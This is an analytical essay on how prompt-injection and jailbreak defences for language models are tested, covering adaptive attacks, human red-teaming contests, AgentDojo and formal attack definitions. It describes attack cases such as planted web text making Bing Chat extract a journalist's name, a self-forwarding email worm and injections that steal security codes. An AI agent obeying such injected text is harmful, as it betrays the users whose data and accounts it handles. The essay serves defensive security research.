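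The contest with more than 500 human participants offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges set in AgentDojo. Participants wrote an injection, watched what the agent did and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place, so they had less information than an adaptive attacker normally has. They still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

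In 29 cases, the people and the automated search attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded in every case. This comparison favours the people, because a crowd of them worked on each case and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

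### "Strictly worse" than a decade earlier

Nasr and colleagues call the testing of language model defences "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences ten years before. They argue that designers of image defences could at least run a strong automated attack that took little compute, so even a test that wasn't tailored to the defence was somewhat informative. Designers of language model defences have no such attack to use if they skip the tailored one. Skilled people still find the best attacks, but testing with many such people is expensive.

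This goes too far as a claim about adaptive testing, since almost no image defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017. The comparison with 2020 is more damaging. Nasr and colleagues also support their description of current practice with examples, not a count of how many defence papers tested adaptively. At least one of the twelve, Data Sentinel, had been tested that way. Its designers reported near-zero failure rates against simple adaptive attacks and the attack by Zou and colleagues. Those tests were closer to the weak adaptive tests of 2020 than to the practice of 2017.

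The defences also failed for some of the same reasons as earlier image defences. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a program takes an ordinary task, uses a known type of attack to insert a second instruction at a random place in the data, and trains the model to prefer the answer to the original task. The model learns to resist attacks that its developers already have. Image researchers had found that training on known attacks didn't protect against new ones, and that adversarial training worked only when they kept generating new attacks against the network during training. *SecAlign* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, suggested generating new attacks on the model at every training step, but only as a possible extension.

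### Objections

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, so the failure of all twelve doesn't show what share of all published defences would fail. Zhan and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 with a partly different selection. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection and got past each one more than half the time.

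The selection left out an important group of systems, including the well-known CaMeL, that have the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because the right plan in most of their chosen scenarios doesn't depend on what the text says, so their attacks were bound to fail there. They add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. Five of the researchers had also helped to write the CaMeL paper. Their stated reason for the omission is sound, but it limits their conclusion to defences that try to make a model resist or detect malicious text. Whether systems designed differently would withstand attack remains open. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes to test CaMeL and similar systems with an attacker who knows their rules. It concludes that "the field is repeating its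 mistake" if these systems fail as the earlier defences did.

The scores aren't comparable either, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase. An attack on an AgentDojo agent succeeded if the agent took a harmful action, and the figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model performed the wrong task. The table therefore shows only how far each defence's adaptive result is from the number its designers published. It can't rank the twelve defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is better than Data Sentinel.

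A more serious objection is that a defence can be useful without being robust. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence isn't robust if any of their adaptive attacks defeats it, and they assume an attacker with ample computing power. But they grant that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. Their contest data also weakly support the objection. When participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. In other comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with a defence. PromptGuard appeared to raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%, which more likely reflects who took part and how hard they tried than any effect of the filter. The MELON figure is too uncertain to prove much, but a defence that made attacks many times harder would still look like a complete failure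 in a test that measures only whether any attack ever succeeded.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that defences are held to a higher standard than attacks. An attack needs to break only one version of one model, under favourable conditions, while a defence has to protect many models against attackers who adapt, without making the models slower or less useful. This may well discourage people from working on defences, and it adds to the incentive problem that Carlini described in 2020. But it doesn't excuse the near-zero attack success rates that defence papers reported, because readers who relied on a figure of 2% would have been badly misled.

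The designers of the twelve defences don't appear to have published a rebuttal. Two of them took part in the attacks. Sitawarin, a lead author with Nasr, had co-written the StruQ paper, and Schulhoff had written a guide to Prompt Sandwiching. Some designers had also acknowledged limits from the start. *SecAlign* claimed strong security even against automated attacks, but added that its designers did not regard it as a standalone solution to prompt injection.

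### Adaptive tests in 2026

Other researchers have since repeated the comparison between static and adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven of the same twelve defences on a much smaller model, and again found that a defence chosen for its static score can fail against an attacker who adapts to it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from chatbots. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret. One defence, ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.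 Some defences can therefore pass a strong adaptive test, and a pass gives developers some evidence that a defence works.

Designers have begun to run such tests on their own work. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each defended model, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues had asked for. The designers of *MINE* (2026), a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents, wrote an attack with full knowledge of how the filter works. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of questions and 23.20% on another. But they tried only one attack design, and most of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' own adaptive tests. The 4.76% figure will be more convincing once other researchers have tried to break the filter.

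Shared benchmarks have changed more slowly. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (ICML 2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li observe that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected in advance. Their own benchmark uses an automated attacker that reads the model's replies and changes its approach each round. Counting only the attacker's first message would have given a success rate of 0–1%.

Language model research also still lacks a standard strong attack comparable to AutoAttack for images. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that new adaptive attacks are hard to compare with earlier ones because few of the earlier ones come with runnable code. The most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% when the attacker could use the full budget. In 2025, the search by Nasr and colleagues beat an undefended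 Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, typically after 13 queries. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer model seems considerably harder to attack.

Better attacks won't reveal every fault in a test, because some faults have nothing to do with the attack. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which places itself in the tradition of Athalye and colleagues, examines what a filter is allowed to read while a tester scores it. With the same attack, prompts, filter and judge, the filter had a significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none, depending on which text the tester had put into one internal field.

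## The view that the new problems are too loosely defined

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped to break the twelve defences, also argue, with Javier Rando and Jie Zhang, that even a strong attack on a language model tests something nobody has properly defined. The image problem, with its 8/255 bound on pixel changes, may have had little to do with real attackers, but researchers could tell whether they were getting better at it. Rando and colleagues first published this argument in 2025. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised it for the ICML conference as *Position*, with the blunter subtitle "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". The argument changed little, though the warning that another decade of work "may fail" became a warning that it "may be failing".

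### The image formula applied to a chat model

Leo Schwinn, who had warned in 2023 that faulty evaluations were about to return, took a similar position with another group of co-authors in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They compare chat models with the image problem, in which the worst that an attacker can do to a single image is

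$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

As before, *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, δ the attacker's change and ε the bound on its size. The network is *f*, with fixed parameters θ learned in training, and the loss 𝓛 is a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from *y*. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss largest. A tester can write all of this into a program, but most of it has no agreed counterpart for a jailbreak of a chat model.

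| Part of the formula | Image classifier | Chat model facing a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original input *x* | A photograph from the test set | None, since the attacker may write the whole prompt |
| Change δ and bound ε | At most 8/255 per pixel, for example | No accepted distance between permitted and forbidden prompts |
| Correct answer *y* | One label | Many acceptable replies, and no formal definition of a harmful one |
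| Loss 𝓛 | Computed from the label and the network's scores | A judge's verdict, or a crude stand-in for it |
| Model *f* | A fixed network that the tester holds | Often a commercial service that changes without notice |
| Maximum | Approximated by following the gradient | A search through practically endless text, with no reliable method |

Without the missing parts, the formula shrinks to

$$\max_{p} J\big(f(p)\big)$$

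where *p* is any text at all and *J* is a judge's score for how harmful the reply is. This allows some silly solutions. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The reply is harmful, but the user has learned nothing and neither has the researcher. Most people wouldn't count this as a jailbreak, yet there is no standard rule for which prompts do count.

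The attacker may also be able to change the model *f*. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. Allowing this for an image classifier would make the attack trivial, because it is easy to train a classifier to make mistakes. A retrained language model may lose some of its general ability and still give the attacker the information they wanted. Researchers therefore have a reason to study such attackers, but they end up comparing defences that were tested against attackers with very different capabilities.

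The judge *J* is another problem because it is usually a language model, so the same kind of system that is under test decides what counts as harm. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer builds the tester's judge into a product and blocks every reply it flags. The product then gets a perfect score by definition, even if the judge misses harmful replies. Replacing the judge with a person doesn't fully solve the problem, since someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports the worry about automated judges, as it found them little better than chance on the output of attacks.

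### Harder to solve and to evaluate

The bound helped defenders as well as testers. It specified exactly which changes they had to withstand, so image researchers could build some defences with a mathematical guarantee covering every change up to a certain size. Rando and colleagues see little hope of this for language models. Developers train a model on known attacks or on disturbances to its internal states, add a filter, or randomly alter the prompt, but none of these methods produces a system whose security can be calculated. Even the guarantee that Schwinn and colleagues examined in 2023 relied on a second model to recognise harm, which nobody could define.

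Attackers also face a harder search, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random and say that the best attacks often come from people. This is the most dated part of their case, given how well automated attackers did in the 2026 tests. But when an automated attack on a language model fails, nobody knows how far it was from the maximum in the formula.

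Defenders also have to show that a model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe too. For an image classifier, they can report accuracy on ordinary test images. But people use chat models for an open-ended range of tasks, so any measure of how much a defence reduces usefulness depends on which tasks the tester picked.

Results are also hard to repeat. Companies update their models without announcing it, and a researcher who queries a commercial chatbot may be testing a model together with filters before and after it. Rando and colleagues count this as an obstacle, although computer security researchers advise examining the whole system. The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. Testing all four layers of Facebook's spam protection is better than testing a single classifier for measuring how much spam gets through, but the other three layers make it harder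 to learn why a classifier fails.

### Prompt injection is the better-defined case

Rando and colleagues rate six research areas against seven difficulties. Jailbreaks and prompt injection get identical marks, with six difficulties each. The only one that doesn't apply to them is telling one piece of training data from another, which matters for research on privacy.

It is hard to see why the two should score the same on defining success. In their own discussion of prompt injection, Rando and colleagues say that the attacker's goal is often clear and that a tester can measure it directly. The loss in the formula then becomes a matter of fact. Some of the input also stays fixed, since an indirect attacker controls the outside data *d* but not the system prompt *s* or the user's message *u*. If *a* is the action that the attacker wants, the problem is

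$$\max_{d}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the agent performs } a \text{ when given } \langle s, u, d\rangle\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the agent does it and 0 if it doesn't. Compared with the image formula, the main thing still missing is a limit on *d*.

Attacks on agents are hard to test in practice. A convincing test needs an agent with working tools, which takes effort to build, so many studies simulate the tools and have a language model judge the result. AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues used, precisely measures both the attack and the agent's usefulness, but adding new tasks to it takes a lot of work. An agent may also call its tools several times before an attack has any visible effect, and researchers often can't see the steps in between, which makes it harder to improve the attack.

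AgentDojo already serves many of the purposes of a standard toy problem for prompt injection, so Rando and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they conclude that one is "inherently difficult" to create. Nasr and colleagues used it to compare static and adaptive attacks on the same defence, much as earlier re-tests had exposed weak image defences. The criticism that the new problems are too loosely defined therefore applies much more to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

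### Two reasons to write a paper

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues complained that the field studied precisely defined but irrelevant problems. The newer complaint is almost the reverse, that the problems are too loosely defined. Rando and colleagues record the obvious reply, that researchers have finally left the toy problem for the real one, in which attackers have no perturbation bound. Researchers could have invented a text equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, such as allowing only a few words before the request or small edits to a sentence, but they mostly chose not to. On this view, securing a model was just as hard in the image era, but the toy problem hid the difficulty.

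Both complaints can be right, because a study may lack either relevance or precision. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for doing this research, studying a real vulnerability or advancing scientific understanding, and they want each paper to state which reason applies. A paper on a real vulnerability needs to involve a clear and immediate harm. Showing that people can manipulate a chatbot into giving harmful answers can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm. A scientific paper needs a formal problem on which others can measure progress, but it doesn't need a plausible attacker.

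This would have settled some of the older dispute. A paper that limits pixel changes to 8/255 to study how networks represent images doesn't need a realistic attacker. Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly to papers that used the same kind of limit and presented the result as a contribution to security.

The rule is harder to apply to defences. Someone who proposes a defence usually wants companies to adopt it and offers an attack success rate as evidence that it works, so the paper makes both a practical and a scientific claim. The near-zero rates first reported for most of the twelve defences were meant to show developers how the defences would fare against real attackers. Even if such a paper declares its purpose, it still needs a result that applies outside the test.

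Researchers may also be poor judges of their own reasons for working on jailbreaks. Rando's post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* complained that jailbreaks were turning into "a new ImageNet competition", after the contest to label a set of photographs most accurately. If anything, the comparison is too generous to jailbreak research, since the ImageNet teams were all scored against the same correct labels. The post advises researchers not to pursue new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. A later version on ICLR Blogposts includes replies from other researchers, one of whom pointed out that people tend to believe their own paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help to decide. Rando thought this was a great point.

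Rando and colleagues also defend toy problems by arguing that if researchers can't make progress on a carefully limited problem, there is little hope for the larger, vaguer one. Carlini and colleagues made a similar case for the image game in 2019, and both arguments have the same gap. A developer can remove one danger of prompt injection by stopping an agent from emailing strangers, even if the model is no more robust and the toy problem stays unsolved.

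### Never saying "purple"

A second reply is that jailbreaks are the easier problem. An image classifier has to label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, so it can't just stop using the label. A chat model has no comparable need to explain how to build explosives, so it could refuse in every context, and its developer wouldn't have to decide when answering is appropriate.

Rando and colleagues answer that "never" is hard to define and check. The same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and an attacker can obtain it through a series of harmless-looking questions. They are also sceptical of defences that look inside a model for signs that it is about to produce harmful output. Later attacks got past similar detectors for adversarial images.

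*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates the difficulty of defining harm from the difficulty of preventing it. The paper counts any reply containing the word "purple" as unsafe, so no judge is needed and the definition is not open to dispute. Existing defences still failed, both those that train the model and those that alter the prompt. Kim and colleagues concluded that such methods could hardly be trusted to enforce a more complicated definition.

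This result supports Rando and colleagues because it shows that a language model problem can be made as exact as the image game, and that researchers learn something by doing so. It also counts against them, because these defences failed even with a perfect definition, so loose definitions can't be the whole reason why defences fail. Like other toy problems, this one has a solution that doesn't carry over. A few lines of ordinary code could search each reply for the word and block it, but nobody can write such a program for harm in general.

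The 2026 version also answers people who think the field is making progress because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but say the worst case has barely improved. The results for Gemini 4 Argon fit both descriptions, since it resisted most attacks but failed more often when the attacker had a larger budget.

### Attempts to restore a bound

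Some researchers have tried to supply the missing ε. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) limits how odd the attacker's text may look. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is. For a prompt of *T* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(t_i \mid t_{i-N+1}, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where *P* is the probability of each token given the few before it. An N-gram model gets these probabilities by counting how often short runs of tokens occur in a large collection of text. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity, and a string of random symbols has a high one. Because the measure comes from a table of counts and not from any particular chatbot, researchers can use it to compare attacks on different models. They also report the computation that each attack needed, so two attacks can be compared at the same cost.

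The proposal to limit perplexity has a practical justification, since some developers already filter out high-perplexity text and an attacker would have to get past those filters. But the limit serves a different purpose from the 8/255 bound, which is meant to keep the correct label the same. A perplexity limit excludes gibberish and makes automated attacks easier to compare, but it barely restricts a person who can write persuasive prompts in good English.

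In the 2025 paper, Schwinn and co-authors promised to look back after a year and see whether anything had changed. As of July 2026, about seventeen months later, no such retrospective was among the publications listed in *Portrait de Leo Schwinn*, a profile on the website of the Canadian AI institute Mila. The list does include another position paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which finds that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

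Schwinn's group has also worked with more practical remedies. Its study of judges used *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox that combines twelve attacks and six datasets in one framework and records the queries, time and computation that each attack uses. A companion package reproduces thirteen judges from earlier work, which suggests how many definitions of "success" were in use. In June 2026, *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), which Schwinn co-wrote, reported that jailbreak research still had no equivalent of AutoAttack.

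## The view that prompt injection research brought security thinking back

Most of the critics discussed so far came to language models from research on adversarial images. The people who first worked on prompt injection came largely from software development and computer security. They started with an application, an outsider who could get text into it, and what the outsider might gain. Their early work looks quite different from the defence papers that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, but the difference shrank once researchers started to benchmark defences.

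### A name borrowed from databases

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which a user asks GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text, and the model instead obeys instructions inside the text. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem and called it a security exploit. It looked to him like SQL injection, because developers who bought access to GPT-3 were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

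Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds each query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a command. An attacker who types a fragment of SQL instead of a username can make the database run it, perhaps deleting a whole table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the username to the database separately.

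The comparison with SQL injection brings in assumptions from computer security. One is that the fault lies in the application, where a developer joined trusted and untrusted text, so the developer is responsible. Another is that a fix should stop every attack of its kind, as a parameterised query does however the attacker words the input. The best image defence at the time still failed on about a third of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

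Willison hoped for an equivalent that would let developers send a model the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately, but injections in its data still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. By April 2023 he thought separate inputs were extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

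David C went further in 2025 and called the comparison dangerous, because security teams that know SQL injection may expect a complete fix for prompt injection. By this account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software, and sees a good chance that nobody will ever find a complete fix for prompt injection.

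The two traditions were never wholly separate. Willison's first post pointed readers to a new academic paper that described the same weakness in terms of handcrafted adversarial examples. That description presented it mainly as a problem for people who train models, while Willison's term, "prompt injection", also made it a problem for anyone who builds software with them.

### A third party with something to gain

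In the earliest examples, the attacker was usually the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. Three of the six researchers worked at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and two worked at a security company.

Greshake and colleagues' threat model covers how the injected text reaches the model as well as what it does. An attacker can put the text on a web page and push the page up the search results, send it in an email, hide it in a code library, or trick users into copying it themselves. The victim may be anyone who searches for a certain topic, one particular person, or an automated system such as a spam filter. Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by harm because they expected the techniques to change. They adapted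 the categories from an existing classification of cyber threats: data theft, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and loss of service.

In one case that Greshake and colleagues describe, a government wants to identify a journalist working on a sensitive subject. It plants text on a page that such journalists are likely to visit. When the journalist's AI assistant reads the page, it starts asking friendly questions and passes the journalist's real name to the attacker. The researchers tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, with one of them playing the journalist. The planted text did not specify a topic or method of persuasion, and the chatbot worked those out from the conversation.

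In another test, a malicious message made a mock email assistant forward it to everyone in the user's address book, spreading like a computer worm. The mock applications had search, email, an address book and a memory, but contained only prepared content and could not reach real systems. For Bing Chat, the researchers kept the planted text in pages on their own computers so that other people's assistants would not find it.

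They also found that Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak but did not stop similar text that arrived in a web page. A test of the model alone would have missed this.

The paper demonstrates that these attacks were possible but gives no success rates. Injections against GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, were clearly weaker than the other attacks. They depended heavily on the surrounding text and lost much of their effect in larger programs.

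Even so, the work by Greshake and colleagues is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for in 2018, since Bing Chat was a real product that someone would have reason to attack. A planted email belongs with spam and malware in Gilmer and colleagues' table of what attackers may submit, because any input will do if it carries the payload. Greshake and colleagues also argued that prompt injection takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model, which gives attackers an economic reason to use it. Apruzzese and colleagues had complained the year before that researchers were overlooking attackers of this kind.

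### A definition that lost the motive

Demonstrations don't let anyone compare defences. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, a paper that later appeared at USENIX Security 2024, supplied a definition and a way to measure success. An application gives a model *f* an instruction *s* and some data *x*. The attacker has another task in mind, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*, and an attack 𝒜 combines these with the original data:

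$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x, s', x')$$

The model then receives *s* followed by *x̃* instead of *x*. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task and not the user's. The attacker can change the data but not the instruction or the model. In these tests, the attacker knows only that the application uses a language model.

Liu and colleagues score an attack by comparing the model's output with *y′*, the correct answer to the attacker's task. Over a set *D* of pairs of user's data and attacker's data, the score is

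$$\mathrm{ASV} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} M\big(f(s \oplus \mathcal{A}(x, s', x')),\; y'\big)$$

where ⊕ joins two texts and *M* measures how good the answer is, from 0 to 1. This understates the danger when a model obeys the attacker but does the job badly. A second measure, the matching rate, therefore replaces *y′* with the answer that the same model gives when someone asks it to do the attacker's task directly. For the strongest of the five attacks, the average score across ten models was 0.62, and the average matching rate was 0.78. Larger models tended to be easier to hijack.

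They also tested ten defences and measured how much each one harmed the application when nobody was attacking it. None was good enough, because those that altered the prompt or the data gave limited protection or made the model worse at its normal work, and the detectors missed many attacks or raised false alarms on clean text.

Liu and colleagues kept the attacker's position but mostly dropped the reason for attacking. They took seven standard language tasks, such as grammar correction, summarising and spam detection, and paired each one as the user's task with each one as the attacker's task, making 49 combinations. In some of these, the attacker wants a grammar checker to say whether an unrelated sentence is positive or negative, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that. The combination in which both tasks are spam detection is more realistic, because the attacker is trying to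 get a spam message labelled as harmless. Image researchers made much the same trade when they gave up a plausible attacker for a number that anyone can compute.

The paper also recommended testing every future defence against at least its five attacks. That is a sensible minimum, but researchers can easily come to treat it as the whole test.

### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought a recognisable attacker back into the measurement with *AgentDojo*. Two of them, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, later helped write the argument that language model problems are too loosely defined.

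AgentDojo simulates four settings in which an agent works for a user. The settings have 74 tools in total, for actions such as sending email, paying bills and booking hotels. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker's goals. For example, a user might ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to send the attacker a security code from the user's inbox by email. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, and each pair is one security test. The 2024 version had 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) used to test a defence, has 949, and the increase is all in the workspace setting.

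| Setting | User tasks (2024) | Attacker's goals (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace: email, calendar, files | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack: team messages, web pages | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel: hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking: payments, statements | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

After each run, an ordinary program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the email went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

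The benchmark reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects, despite the attacker's text. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. The first two keep a tester from rewarding an agent that does nothing.

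In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's user tasks even without an attack. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones followed the attacker's instructions but failed to complete the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that AgentDojo can account for this by also running each attacker's goal as if the user had requested it, which shows the most the agent could achieve for an attacker.

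Results also varied widely between settings. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, probably because the attacker had written much of what the agent read there. One travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, never succeeded. The agent often did only one of the two, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack even though either action alone would probably harm the user.

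Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge improves the chance of success, and few image papers had made a comparable measurement. A message to GPT-4o that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Naming both correctly raised the success rate only to 47.7%, while getting one name wrong roughly halved it, to about 23%.

### The attacker in official guidance

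Public bodies that advise on security describe prompt injection in similar terms. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants to damage and what the attacker must control to do it. Three of its categories are long established in computer security: making a system unavailable, corrupting what it does, and exposing private information. Indirect prompt injection falls under all three, and it requires the attacker to be able to change an outside source that the model will read. NIST added a fourth category for generative AI, misuse, which covers attempts to get round a developer's restrictions on what a model may produce. Jailbreaks fall under this new category rather than the established three, which fits the earlier point that a jailbreak often has no clear victim.

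NIST and Willison both compare the weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C prefers the comparison to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. For example, the sender of an email can't read the recipient's other messages, but might trick the recipient's assistant into using its access to them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but may never fully repair a language model. They should therefore assume that an attacker who gets text into the model can do the worst that its tools allow. If that risk is too great, they may have to do without the model.

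OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. *LLM01*, an early entry on prompt injection, describes an attacker who manipulates the model into doing what the attacker wants. In most of its examples, someone benefits from the attack, such as a job applicant whose CV makes the model recommend them. The entry recommends ordinary security measures: giving the model only the access it needs, asking the user before sending or deleting emails, and treating the model as an untrusted user. But it also classes jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, the confusion that Willison complained about.

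The 2026 edition, published in August, seems to have loosened the definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection now includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That wording does not require an attacker. Practitioners still ranked prompt injection first, for the third year running, although it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had gone by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks become public because companies work hard to stop them. This may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were trying.

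### One fixed attack, many defence papers

By 2024, prompt injection research had a plausible attacker, a victim and an objective test of success, but little adaptive testing. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that a static set of attacks is unsatisfactory because it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add their own attacks. One defence that did well in their tests was repeating the user's request after each tool result. They thought it was unlikely to survive an attacker who adapted to it, and Nasr and colleagues later confirmed this.

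But AgentDojo had to include some attacks, and one message, telling the agent that it has something important to do first, clearly outperformed the others. The benchmark's own "adaptive" attack only picked the best of four ready-made messages for each task, which raised success rates by about another 10%. Anyone with a new defence could download the benchmark, run the standard message and report a low attack success rate. The re-test of Meta-SecAlign by Nasr and colleagues shows that such a result may be weak evidence that a defence works.

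*AutoPI* (2026) reports that most published defences include results on AgentDojo, but nobody seems to have counted how many used only the attacks included in the benchmark. The closest thing to a survey is *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), by Jia, Shao and colleagues, several of whom had worked with Liu on the formal definition. They found that earlier studies had not tested defences thoroughly against both existing and adaptive attacks, with varied user and attacker tasks, and that the defences did worse under such testing.

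Recent papers test more carefully, but only on a small scale. *SecOPD* aims to resist adaptive injections, but its AgentDojo test uses the standard message. *SecPO* (2026) uses the standard message on all the tasks and adaptive attacks on only 80 pairs, about 8% of the total, none of them from the banking setting. Both also repeat the user's request during the test, so their AgentDojo scores reflect the combined effect of the trained model and the reminder.

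The samples are most likely small because adaptive attacks on agents take so much computation. *SecPO* notes that each query by an adaptive attacker requires a complete run of the agent, which may involve several rounds of reasoning and tool use. Nasr and colleagues limited their automated search to 800 queries. At that limit, attacking all 949 pairs could take about 760,000 runs, compared with 64,000 for 80 pairs. Image researchers could test a defence adaptively on thousands of pictures because each attempt took very little computation. People who test agents have a better reason to run fewer adaptive attacks, but that doesn't make the standard message a better test.

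### What the simulation leaves out

AgentDojo assumes that the malicious text reaches the agent, whereas Greshake and colleagues had counted delivery as part of the attack. The benchmark places the text where an outsider could plausibly put it and where the agent will read it during the user's task. A 50% success rate on AgentDojo therefore applies only to messages that arrive, and a real attacker might have to send thousands of emails or build a popular website before one does. None of the three measures covers the resources the attack required or whether the victim would have noticed it.

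The simulation also makes some attacks impossible. Each task starts fresh, so an injection can't stay inactive until the user asks for something that needs more powerful tools. Debenedetti and colleagues listed this as a gap. Greshake and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a mock assistant could save an injection in its memory and come under the attacker's control again in a later session.

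A program that checks for harm by looking for emails and payments is poorly suited to attacks that change only an agent's answer. For example, a hotel could plant text that gets an agent to recommend it, and nothing in the user's accounts would change. Debenedetti and colleagues mention this case because separating an agent's planning from outside text would not prevent it. It falls under manipulated content in Greshake and colleagues' classification.

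Even a correct reading of the accounts can mislead. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which turns outside text into images as a defence, includes tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which no attack succeeded under the default system prompt. When the researchers read through the runs, they found that the agent had often put off a payment because the request lacked details. It might have paid an attacker who supplied them, so the result may have overstated the model's security. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act, so that they would measure resistance rather than hesitation.

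### Newer benchmarks in 2026

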